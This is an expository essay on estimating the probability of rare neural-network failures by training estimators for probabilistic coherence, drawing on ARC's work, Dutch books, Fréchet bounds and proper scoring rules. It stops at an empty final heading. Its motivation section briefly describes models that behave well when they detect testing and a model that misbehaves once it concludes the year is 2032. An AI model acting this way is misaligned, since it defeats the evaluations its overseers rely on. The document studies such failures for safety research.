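# Training probability estimators by consistency instead of labels, and what this can establish about rare events

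## The quantity to be estimated and why it has no labels

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a program does something it almost never does. The program is typically a neural network, and the event is a failure too rare to appear in testing, such as a harmful output on one input in a billion. Engineers usually measure a failure rate by running the system many times and counting the failures. At one in a billion, this takes too many runs to be practical, so an estimator (a program that outputs a number for a probability or an expected value) has to use another method. Training such an estimator is also difficult, because training normally requires correct answers and nobody has them for rare events. One alternative is to train the estimator for consistency, penalising it whenever its estimates together violate the laws of probability. It is an open question whether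 a small probability obtained this way is also accurate.

### The target

Let D be a probability distribution over inputs and M the network. Let C be a detector, a second program that reads the network's output and returns 1 if the output counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Chaining the two programs gives a single function f(x) = C(M(x)), and the target is

p = the probability that f(x) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

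The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, poses the problem in this form in its post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Anyone with the weights can run f on any input and inspect every intermediate value. If the inputs are strings of 100 bits, each equally likely, p is the average of 2¹⁰⁰ zeros and ones, a definite number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation* that a network that makes random choices can be treated the same way, by counting the random bits as part of the input.

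Building the detector C is a separate hard problem, because a capable network might produce harmful outputs that C fails to flag. The p defined above is the probability that C flags an output, whether or not C is correct.

Jacob Hilton and Gabe Wu studied the problem in small language models with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranks a particular token (a word fragment) as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this event had a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method as much computing time as about 65,000 runs of the model.

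### What sampling costs

Suppose one draws n inputs, runs f on each and reports the fraction of hits. The standard deviation of that fraction is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error e, and for small p this rearranges to

n ≈ 1/(p e²).

For p = 10⁻⁹ and a relative error of 10%, n is about 10¹¹, because that error requires about a hundred hits and a hit occurs on average once per billion runs. The same figure follows from the benchmark in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, where 1/ε² runs give an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of f.

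Seeing the event once takes fewer runs than reliably estimating its probability. At p = 10⁻⁹, three billion runs give a 95% chance of at least one hit. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same distinction for a model reciting its training data almost word for word, and reports a gap of orders of magnitude between detection and reliable estimation. A million runs at p = 10⁻⁹ usually produce no hits, and a sample with no hits looks the same whether p is 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹² or 0.

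Hilton and Wu could measure the true probabilities once by sampling, because their models were tiny. Hilton puts the number of samples at a billion, which still leaves only a few hits for the rarest tokens. In other cases, no feasible number of samples would be enough. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

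Better sampling methods reduce the number of samples needed. Importance sampling draws inputs from a substitute distribution on which the event is more common, then weights each hit by how much more likely that input was under D than under the substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that samples only from the original model but keeps shifting computation towards partial texts that look likely to end in the event. In Hilton and Wu's experiments, importance sampling beat every method based on modelling the network's internal values. But all these sampling methods must find samples in which the event occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and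 returns exactly zero. In the extreme case of a network that computes the hash function SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the output bits as fair coin flips still gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### Why an estimate could do what a search cannot

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in p because of a weakness in adversarial training, the standard method for removing rare failures. A red team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model until those inputs become harmless. The training can't begin until the team finds a bad input. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists ways the team could miss one: ordinary users may try kinds of inputs that the team never did, attackers may spend more effort than the team, or the model may behave well whenever it detects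 signs of a test. The post suggests treating the red team's procedure as a distribution D and estimating how likely that procedure is to find a bad input. An estimate of one in a trillion is informative even if the team never finds one, and developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspapers with altered dates, but a capable model would notice the inconsistencies, perhaps because the president has the wrong name. So the testers randomise the name, along with every other detail they are unsure of. Almost all the resulting newspapers are still unconvincing, but a few might work. An estimator that found the model's internal check for each detail could work out the probability that all the checks pass together, without the testers having to write a newspaper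 that passes them.

This makes the search easier but doesn't remove the need for it. If the red team's distribution gives the dangerous input zero probability, p is zero and a perfect estimator will output zero. ARC also concedes that accurate estimation for arbitrary f is at least NP-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. It hopes, more narrowly, to detect when a model misbehaves deliberately, and a rough estimate may be enough for that.

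*Competing with sampling* gives a short example of how knowing a network's structure can replace most of the samples. Suppose C flags an output exactly when three conditions all hold, each condition has probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. Then p is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the event, but the Alignment Research Center estimates that about 3 million runs are enough to measure the three conditions separately. If each run tests all three conditions, 3 million runs would produce about three hits for each, which is enough to estimate p to within an order of magnitude. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 300 million runs, compared with 10²⁰ for direct sampling.

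The estimate depends almost entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a shared cause triggers all three at once on one input in a billion, the true p is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly miss it. We can estimate the three factors from the samples, but we need knowledge of the network to justify multiplying them.

### Hand-designed and learned estimators

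Most existing estimators that use structure rely on fixed, hand-written rules for passing a distribution through a computation. Christiano and his co-authors give a simple set of rules for circuits of logic gates. Each input bit is 1 with probability ½. The probability that an AND gate outputs 1 is estimated as the product of the probabilities that its two inputs are 1. For an OR gate, the estimate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that its two inputs are 0. The rules rest on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a reason not to. On their three-input example, the rules give 30/64 (about 0.47), but the true value is 0.25 because two of the gates share an input and are therefore positively correlated.

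More elaborate rules account for such correlations. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, these rules can now estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, with less computation than sampling, when averaged over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that the rules do not account for. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning such structure into something an estimator can use.

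A learned estimator might get around this. It would take in a description of f and D and output an estimate of p, and training might equip it to exploit patterns that nobody has written a rule for. The natural training target is a label, the true value of p, but at p = 10⁻⁹ each label takes about 10¹¹ runs of the network to obtain. A modest training set of 10,000 labels would take 10¹⁵ runs.

Single runs are a poor substitute for labels when p is very small. Each run gives a 0 or a 1 whose expected value is exactly p, so an estimator fitted to enough runs would converge on the truth. But a million runs at p = 10⁻⁹ will nearly always give a million zeros, and the estimate that fits them best is zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same shortage for a scoring model that is meant to learn which half-finished texts lead to a rare event. Only one hit is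 expected per 1/p runs, so training the scorer becomes a rare-event problem itself. Labels could also come from small functions, where enumerating every input is feasible, but nothing in the training would check that the skill carries over to large networks.

In 2022 Christiano and his co-authors wrote that heuristic estimates "need not be calibrated" but should still satisfy simple coherence properties. For example, the estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of X + Y should equal the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares conditions on an estimator's estimates of its own outputs with a different standard, accuracy, which requires errors to average to zero over a distribution of problems. Checking whether the estimates of X, Y and X + Y are consistent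 requires only those estimates, whereas checking accuracy requires the true values.

Both papers use coherence to describe a good estimator, as a guide for people searching for one. Training an estimator to be coherent is a short further step, because we can measure how far its outputs violate any equation that should hold among them, and train it to reduce that violation. Other label-free checks can be used for training in the same way, such as agreement between models of a network's activations at different layers, or a score for how much surprise remains given an explanation. But coherence does not guarantee that the estimates are right, and the 2022 paper never claimed that it does.

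### Coherence, anchors and errors in ratio

A set of estimates is coherent if all of them could come from one probability distribution. For a rare output A and a property B of the input, the probability of A must equal the probability of "A with B" plus that of "A without B". This equation is a consistency constraint. If an estimator gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ for A and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the two parts, the two sides differ by 1 × 10⁻⁶, which is called the residual.

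An anchor is a value that we can know without labels and that ties the estimates to the actual function. For example, if D puts all its weight on a single input x, then p is f(x), which we can compute by running the network once.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome or the true probability is known. It is proper if the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting honestly. Squared error is proper. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

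Calibration means that events given a certain probability happen about that often. For small probabilities, it matters a lot whether error is measured as a difference or a ratio, and tail calibration requires the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities to be close to 1. For example, a model that answers a billion queries a day fails about a thousand times a day if its failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, but only about once if p is 10⁻⁹, even though the two probabilities differ by less than a millionth.

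Squared error depends on the difference between the true probability and the estimate, so Parulekar and Liu mark it as failing to treat equal ratios equally across scales. They compare it with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate. (ARC's post on language models inverts this ratio, but only the form given here is a proper loss.) When the true probability p is 10⁻⁹, the two penalties are as follows.

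| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | infinite |
| 10⁻¹⁰ (ten times too low) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ (twice too high) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.19 |
| 10⁻⁸ (ten times too high) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero gets the same penalty as an estimate of twice the true probability, and 1/81 of the penalty for an estimate ten times the true probability. All the penalties in that column are so small that they would barely affect training. Yet an estimator that always outputs zero is worthless. It gives a safe network and a dangerous one the same score, and because its output never changes, developers who train a network against it can't use it to tell which changes would make the network safer.

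The Itakura–Saito loss would immediately rule out an estimator that always outputs zero, but computing it requires the true p, which is the missing label. The coherence check in the example above does not rule out this estimator, because 0 = 0 + 0 leaves no residual. Randomly sampled anchors help little. If p = 10⁻⁹ and we run the network on a million inputs drawn from D, the estimator has a 99.9% chance of matching every result.

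## Finding out what the constraints leave undetermined

An estimator that always outputs zero can pass a coherence check and match a million sampled anchors, because these tests don't determine the rare event's probability. A developer can discover this on paper before training anything. The developer lists every quantity the estimator will estimate, every constraint training will impose, and every available anchor, then looks for two sets of values that satisfy all the constraints and match all the anchors but give the rare event different probabilities. If two such sets exist, training on those constraints and anchors can't show which is correct, however low the training loss falls.

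Most laws of probability are linear equations or inequalities, so a computer can do this search by solving two linear programmes (a standard type of optimisation problem). One finds the smallest probability the rare event can have under the constraints, and the other finds the largest. If the two are equal, the constraints fix the answer. Otherwise, every value in between also satisfies the constraints, and something else, such as the estimator's random starting weights, determines which value training produces.

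### Coherence on its own

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out exactly which sets of estimates are coherent. For a given list of events, a possible world specifies, without contradiction, which of them happen. If A means "E₁, E₂ and E₃ all happen", for example, no possible world contains A without E₁. De Finetti's theorem says that a set of estimates is coherent exactly when the worlds can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1, such that each event's estimated probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) discusses de Finetti's geometric description of this result. Each world is a point with one coordinate per event, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the coherent estimates fill the smallest convex region containing those points.

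Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, presents the theorem in terms of betting, another form that de Finetti used. Suppose an estimator gives A a probability of 0.02 and E₁ a probability of 0.01, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells it a ticket that pays 1 if A happens, for 0.02, and buys from it a ticket that pays 1 if E₁ happens, for 0.01. The trader is 0.01 ahead. If A happens, E₁ happens too and the two payouts cancel. If only E₁ happens, the trader collects another 1. The estimator loses in every world. A set of bets like this is a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when no weighting of the possible worlds reproduces the estimates. (*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) gives an equivalent criterion that uses penalties for inaccuracy instead of bets.)

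Looking for a Dutch book requires only the estimates and the logical relations between the events, so Andrews proposes it as a label-free test for language models. But coherence alone excludes no distribution, because every weighting of the worlds produces coherent estimates, including weightings that give A no weight. Andrews acknowledges that the probabilities behind a coherent set of answers could be arbitrary, and that a model can be coherent but poorly calibrated.

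### Three events at one in a hundred

Suppose a harmful output A requires three conditions inside the network, E₁, E₂ and E₃, to hold at once, and each holds on one input in 100. With about 10,000 runs, we can measure each frequency to within 10%, so these frequencies can serve as anchors.

There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of conditions, and so eight unknown weights. The three anchors and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 give only four equations. The table shows three of the many solutions and the entropy of each, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

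| Arrangement | No condition holds | Exactly one | Exactly two | All three (A) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.2419 |
| Independent | 0.970299 | 0.029403 | 0.000297 | 0.000001 | 0.2424 |
| Always together | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0808 |

A can't be more probable than its least probable condition, so its probability is at most 0.01. It can be as low as 0, because conditions this rare may never all occur together. In general, the lower limit for three events is the sum of their probabilities minus 2, or 0 if that is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and every value between them is coherent.

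More measurements can reduce the upper limit without raising the lower one. Suppose testers also count how often each pair of conditions holds together, and find that each pair does so on one input in 10,000, as it would if the conditions were independent. The upper limit for A then falls to 10⁻⁴, but the lower limit stays at 0 because three conditions can be independent in pairs and still never all hold at once.

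This is true of rare events in general. If we remove all the inputs on which A happens from the true distribution and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1, A has probability 0. The probability of every other event changes by at most p, the true probability of A. If p is 10⁻⁹, a million random inputs can't reveal the change unless one of them triggers A, which is very unlikely. So coherence will almost never let the testers rule out a probability of zero for A, whatever else they measure on those inputs.

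### What independence adds

The presumption of independence gives one value from the range, 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints, gives the same value. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) explains that when the constraints concern only single events, the distribution with the highest entropy makes those events independent. According to *Maximum Entropy* (2009), the method keeps events independent because there is no evidence against it, whereas known independence is a further constraint that the user has to impose.

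Entropy would be hard to use as a training objective for rare events, because it barely changes in the tail. The entropy of the "never together" arrangement is less than 0.0005 bits below the maximum. For the arrangement closest to independence that rules out A, the difference is only about 1.5 millionths of a bit. An optimiser would have to be extremely precise to tell 10⁻⁶ from 0 by entropy, so it is better to multiply the probabilities directly.

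Assuming independence can make a small sample cover many more cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a method that samples vectors of the network's internal values just before the output and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. The method then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to register an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

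Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, two internal values can become extreme on the same rare inputs but have zero correlation because their signs are random. Parulekar and Liu point out that the internal values of language models have heavy tails and large outliers, which can remain after the step that removes correlations. In their experiments, the method's errors on rare events were mostly overestimates.

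The presumption of independence fails in some number theory problems. Christiano and colleagues apply it to the question of how often x and x + 1 are both prime. It predicts infinitely many such pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. For a³ + b³ = c³ with positive whole numbers, it gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there are none. Finding no solution among values up to a million would have been only weak evidence of a mistake, because the heuristic gives about a 5% chance of that result. An algebraic identity overturns the estimate because it turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions are not independent of each other. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability of 1 allowed for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

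If someone does find the connection, they can often keep a weaker form of the assumption. Suppose that one input in 1,000 contains some feature Z, and that on those inputs each of the three conditions holds half the time. To keep each condition at 0.01 overall, it must hold on about 0.95% of the other inputs. If the conditions are independent once we know whether Z is present, then

P(A) ≈ 0.001 × 0.5³ + 0.999 × 0.0095³ ≈ 1.26 × 10⁻⁴,

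which is about 126 times the original estimate. Christiano and colleagues take this rule from the mathematician Terence Tao, who calls it the "advanced heuristic": treat events as independent given whatever is known to correlate them. Testers could also have noticed the problem by counting pairs. In 100,000 runs, each pair of conditions would hold together about 34 times, compared with 10 if they were independent.

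Assuming independence can also give estimates that are exact on average but wrong in a particular case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three variables has a required value. Random values satisfy a clause with probability 7/8, so assuming the clauses are independent gives (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67 for a formula with three clauses. The true probability for ARC's example formula is 0.625, although the independence estimate is exact when averaged over randomly chosen formulas. Trained networks are not chosen at random, and ARC warns that if training selected a formula for being easy to satisfy, an estimate that treated it as random would be very bad.

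### A case where the constraints are enough

In the three-event example, the weights of the possible worlds were unknown. But if we treat each complete input as a possible world, D gives the weights, and running the network on an input shows whether A happens there. Given these weights and outcomes, a simple consistency constraint has only one solution. The proof and the error formula below are this text's own, though the constraint has the same form as the equations behind temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method.

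Let the inputs be strings of n bits, all equally likely. For any string s of up to n bits, let G(s) be the estimated probability that f = 1 given that the input starts with s. With the empty string ∅, nothing about the input is given, so G(∅) is the estimate of p. We require that

G(s) = ½ (G(s0) + G(s1)) for every s shorter than n bits, and

G(x) = f(x) for every complete input x.

The averaging equation holds for the true probabilities because the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The equation for complete inputs supplies the anchors, each of which requires one run.

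Let V(s) be the fraction of inputs starting with s on which f = 1. V is the only function that satisfies both equations. To prove this, suppose G satisfies them. On complete inputs, G = V because both equal f. Now suppose that G = V for all strings of k + 1 bits, and take a string s of k bits. G(s) is the average of G(s0) and G(s1), which equal V(s0) and V(s1) by assumption. V(s) is the same average, because half of the inputs that start with s continue with 0 and half with 1, so G(s) = V(s). Repeating this step until no bits are left gives G(∅) = V(∅) = p.

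For instance, if n = 3 and f = 1 only on 111, the equations imply G(11) = ½, G(1) = ¼ and G(∅) = ⅛. The 7 averaging equations and 8 anchors together determine all 15 unknowns. Without the anchors, any constant would satisfy the averaging equations, so an estimator that output 0.3 for every string would have zero residuals.

### How small residuals add up

A trained estimator will satisfy the equations only approximately. Define the residual as r(s) = G(s) − ½ (G(s0) + G(s1)) for shorter strings and r(x) = G(x) − f(x) for complete inputs. The error at s is G(s) − V(s). Since V satisfies the averaging equation exactly, subtracting it gives

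error(s) = r(s) + ½ (error(s0) + error(s1)).

Applying this to the empty string, then to the two one-bit strings, and so on down to the complete inputs, gives

G(∅) − p = r̄₀ + r̄₁ + … + r̄ₙ,

where r̄ₖ is the average residual, with its sign, over all strings of k bits. In other words, if we build an input by adding random bits one at a time, the expected sum of the residuals along the way is the error in the estimate of p.

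Suppose n is 40, the anchors match exactly, and the average residual at each of the 40 levels above them is 10⁻⁶. The error is then 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40,000 times as large as a p of 10⁻⁹. Positive and negative residuals can cancel, but a squared loss is the same whether or not they do. To guarantee an error below 10% of p without relying on cancellation, the average size of the residuals at each level would have to be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The corresponding squared loss is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, far too small to see on an ordinary training curve.

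One could try to correct the estimate by following random paths, averaging the residuals and subtracting the result. This works if the sampled paths include the residuals that matter, but the sample will usually miss large residuals on very rare inputs.

### The shortage of anchors

The always-zero estimator is the extreme case. If G(s) = 0 for every string, all the averaging equations hold exactly, and so does every anchor where f = 0. Only the anchors where f = 1 are violated. The residual at each of them is −1, and the error formula correctly gives a total error of −p. These informative anchors are as rare as positive labels. When p = 10⁻⁹, a million random inputs include one with a probability of only about 0.001, and otherwise the training loss is exactly zero. Correcting the estimate by sampling residuals doesn't help either, because for this estimator the correction just counts the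 sampled inputs where f = 1, which is ordinary sampling.

Many other wrong answers also pass. If a function g agrees with f on the sampled inputs, then whatever g does on the rest, its true fractions satisfy every averaging equation and every sampled anchor. With 100-bit inputs, a million anchors cover a negligible part of the input space, so the equations permit almost any value of p between 0 and 1. Statistics gives a tighter limit, because if p were above 3 × 10⁻⁶, a million random inputs would have less than a 5% chance of containing no hits. But that limit comes from ordinary sampling alone, and the averaging equations do not improve it.

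Training also pushes the estimate towards zero. Suppose the estimator outputs the same small value c for every string. The averaging equations then hold, and at each sampled input where f = 0 the squared residual is c², which is smallest when c = 0.

Training for consistency can make a sensible estimate worse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, when it is computationally infeasible to determine which. A reasonable estimate of p is 1/(2N), halfway between its possible values of 0 and 1/N. Giving this answer for every string violates every anchor slightly, so training on sampled anchors would reduce it to 0. ARC reaches a similar conclusion about estimators that model the network's internal values with a fully consistent distribution. Such a distribution corresponds to some distribution over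 real inputs, so its estimate can be above 0 only if a triggering input exists. Since the estimator can't determine whether one exists, it generally has to answer 0. ARC suggests that good estimates might instead come from a set of numbers that no distribution could produce, as long as nobody knows of a specific inconsistency among them.

Satisfying the equations perfectly would also be at least as hard as finding a triggering input. If there is an input on which f = 1, anyone with the exact G could find one in n steps by starting from the empty string and repeatedly adding a bit that keeps G above zero. If f is a network that checks whether its input's SHA-256 hash matches a chosen value, this search would break the hash function. An efficient estimator probably can't satisfy the equations exactly for every f, so a practical one needs other information about where the triggering inputs are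 or how common they are.

### Where the missing information could come from

It could come from searching for inputs where f = 1 instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them. One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods takes a random walk through the inputs, favouring those that give the target token a high score. They note that this is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training.

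To estimate p, the search has to establish how common hits are under D, as well as find one. If f(x) = 1 for a single n-bit input x, and the estimates can't be negative, the averaging equations imply only that G(∅) is at least 2⁻ⁿ. For 100-bit inputs, this bound is about 10⁻³⁰.

Multilevel splitting does this by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine factors of 0.1, and 1,000 independent samples per factor would estimate each to within about 10% and the product to within about 30%. The method scores each sample by how close it is to the event, discards those below a threshold, copies the survivors and changes the copies at random, then repeats with a higher threshold. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a language model's internal values, so they don't need to find a text that triggers the event. However, they sample from a distribution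 fitted to those values, and any mismatch with the real distribution affects the estimate. Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually as samples approach the event. A check that compares a hash with a stored value only passes or fails, so it provides no useful intermediate levels.

Reading the program can also supply anchors for large groups of inputs. Suppose f = 1 exactly when the first 30 bits are all 1. Someone who understands the code knows that G = 0 for the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to 29 ones followed by a zero, and that G = 1 for 30 ones. These 31 anchors cover every possible input, and the averaging equations then give G(∅) = 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Evaluating f on a million random inputs would almost certainly give only zeros. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this deduction from the induction used in sampling. Learning the value of f on one input directly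 changes one term in the average, and any larger revision assumes that other inputs behave similarly.

Real networks are rarely this easy to read, so an analyst usually has to combine their structure with an assumption such as independence. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that flags an output only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds a feature in the network responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the analyst also assumes that the features are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ that all 20 are active together. An estimator trained only to agree with the 20 measured frequencies and the laws of probability could output any value from 0 to 0.01 and still satisfy all of these constraints.

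## Penalising violations of the probability axioms

An estimator that only has to obey the laws of probability and match some measured frequencies can still give almost any estimate for a rare event. Training it for coherence might make its estimates better than they were before. Measuring a violation requires only the estimates, not labels. A theorem guarantees that correcting an incoherent set of estimates improves their total score, but the estimate for the rare event can get worse while the total improves.

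### From related questions to a loss

The procedure starts with a question such as "How likely is A?", where A means that the detector flags the network's output. The developer writes questions that are logically related to it, puts each one to the estimator separately, and measures how far the answers violate rules such as these:

| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
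| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) P(not B) |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) apply ten checks of this kind to language models that forecast world events. They have one model write the related questions, then ask a model to reject any that don't have the intended logical relation, such as a "negation" whose detailed terms differ from the original question's. An estimator for neural networks could skip this step, because its events are programs. For example, "A and B" is a program that runs the tests for A and B and returns 1 if both tests return 1.

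The next step is to turn the violations into a number. The simplest loss is the squared residual. Paleka and colleagues instead use the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers, in a market whose payouts follow a logarithmic scoring rule. For a question and its negation, let a be the estimate for A, and let b be 1 minus the estimate for "not A", which is the probability of A that the second answer implies. The guaranteed profit is

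V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1−a)(1−b))).

V is zero when a and b are equal. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the question pairs they took from prediction markets.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programmes to find the largest guaranteed profit across many related events at once. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models to forecast events built from stock returns and found substantial incoherence. It increased when the events had richer logical relations, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold.

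A developer can add such a measure to the training loss, or use it to adjust the estimator's answers without changing its weights. The second method, called projection, replaces each incoherent set of answers with the nearest coherent set.

### Why projection improves the total score

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty in every possible world. This holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, with penalties summed over all the events. For any coherent set, every other set of estimates gets a higher total penalty in at least one world.

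The proof is easiest to see with the Brier score, a squared error that equals (1 − q)² for an estimate q if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. In de Finetti's geometric picture, the coherent estimates fill a convex region whose corners are the possible worlds. The total penalty in a world is the squared distance from the estimates to that world's corner.

Let f be an incoherent point, g the coherent point nearest to it, and v any of the corners. The angle at g between the line to f and the line to v must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the region and end closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. It follows that

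|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².

When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, this is Pythagoras's theorem. So whichever world is real, replacing f with g lowers the penalty by at least |f − g|². For other proper scoring rules, the same argument works with a different measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, define incoherence as the distance from f to g under the chosen rule, so replacing f with g improves the score by at least the amount of incoherence.

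### How the tail estimate can get worse

Suppose an estimator gives 0.02 for A and 0.90 for "not A". The two should add up to 1 but add up to 0.92. Adding half of the missing 0.08 to each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.06 and 0.94.

| Outcome | Brier penalty for 0.02 and 0.90 | Brier penalty for 0.06 and 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1.7704 | 1.7672 |
| A does not happen | 0.0104 | 0.0072 |

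The penalty falls by 0.0032 in both rows, which is 0.04² + 0.04², as the proof predicts.

If the true probability of A is 10⁻⁶, the original estimate is 20,000 times too high and the projected one is 60,000 times too high. When A doesn't happen, the penalty on the estimate for A rises from 0.0004 to 0.0036, but the penalty on the one for "not A" falls from 0.01 to 0.0036. The total penalty falls because the original estimate for "not A" had the larger error.

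It would have been better to keep 0.02 for A and change "not A" to 0.98. This pair's loss is only 0.0008 when A doesn't happen, but it is 1.9208 when A does, which is more than the original pair's. The coherent pairs that have a lower loss than the original whether or not A happens all give A a probability between about 0.059 and 0.072. The correction therefore has to roughly triple the estimate to guarantee an improvement even in the one case in a million where A happens.

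Other scoring rules give different projections. Hess and Levine show that, with the logarithmic rule, projecting the estimates for a set of mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, shifts the log odds of every estimate by the same amount. For a pair such as A and "not A", the projected odds of A are the geometric mean of the two odds that the answers imply for A. The geometric mean of 1 to 49 and 1 to 9 is 1 to 21, so the projected estimate is 1/22, or about 0.045. This is smaller than 0.06 but more than twice the original estimate.

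Projection can also make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose the estimator correctly gives 10⁻⁶ for A but gives 0.999 for "not A", an error of a tenth of a percent. Under the Brier score, the projected estimate for A is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 500 times too high. Under the logarithmic rule, it is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 32 times too high. If the estimator instead rounds its estimate for "not A" up to 1, the logarithmic projection moves the estimate for A to 0.

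A developer who trusted the estimate for A more than the estimate for "not A" could give the estimate for A more weight. In the first example, weighting it 99 times as heavily under the Brier score would move it only from 0.02 to 0.0208. Hess and Levine describe one case where the weights are clearly justified. If each estimate is the frequency of an event in a known number of independent trials, weighting a version of the logarithmic distance by those numbers gives the coherent estimates that make the observed frequencies most likely. The developer has to know the numbers of trials, though. The incoherence shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one.

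### Measuring violations as ratios

Part of the problem is that squared residuals in the tail are tiny even when the relative error is large. In the earlier example, the estimator gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ for A and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for each of its two parts, so the squared residual is only 10⁻¹². The developer could instead penalise the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The ratio is 1.5, so the loss would be about 0.16, which is large enough to train on.

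This helps the estimator divide the tail correctly among its parts, but doesn't set the size of the tail. If we multiply all three estimates by 1,000, the ratio is still 1.5 and the loss is the same. The same is true of every rule that relates A only to events contained in A, because we can multiply the weight of every world in which A happens by some factor and rescale the other worlds, and the distribution stays coherent with all the ratios inside A unchanged.

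Changing the estimate for a rare event A changes the estimates for common events only slightly. If P(A) rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, the probability of "not A" falls by about a millionth. To determine how probable rare events are, the estimator would need either estimates for common events that are accurate to that precision or a relation between rare events and something measurable. The conditional rule provides such a relation if the developer can find a common event B that contains A and can estimate both P(B) and P(A given B). Coherence then requires P(A) to equal the product of these two estimates, but the developer has to obtain them by other means.

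### Making forecasters consistent

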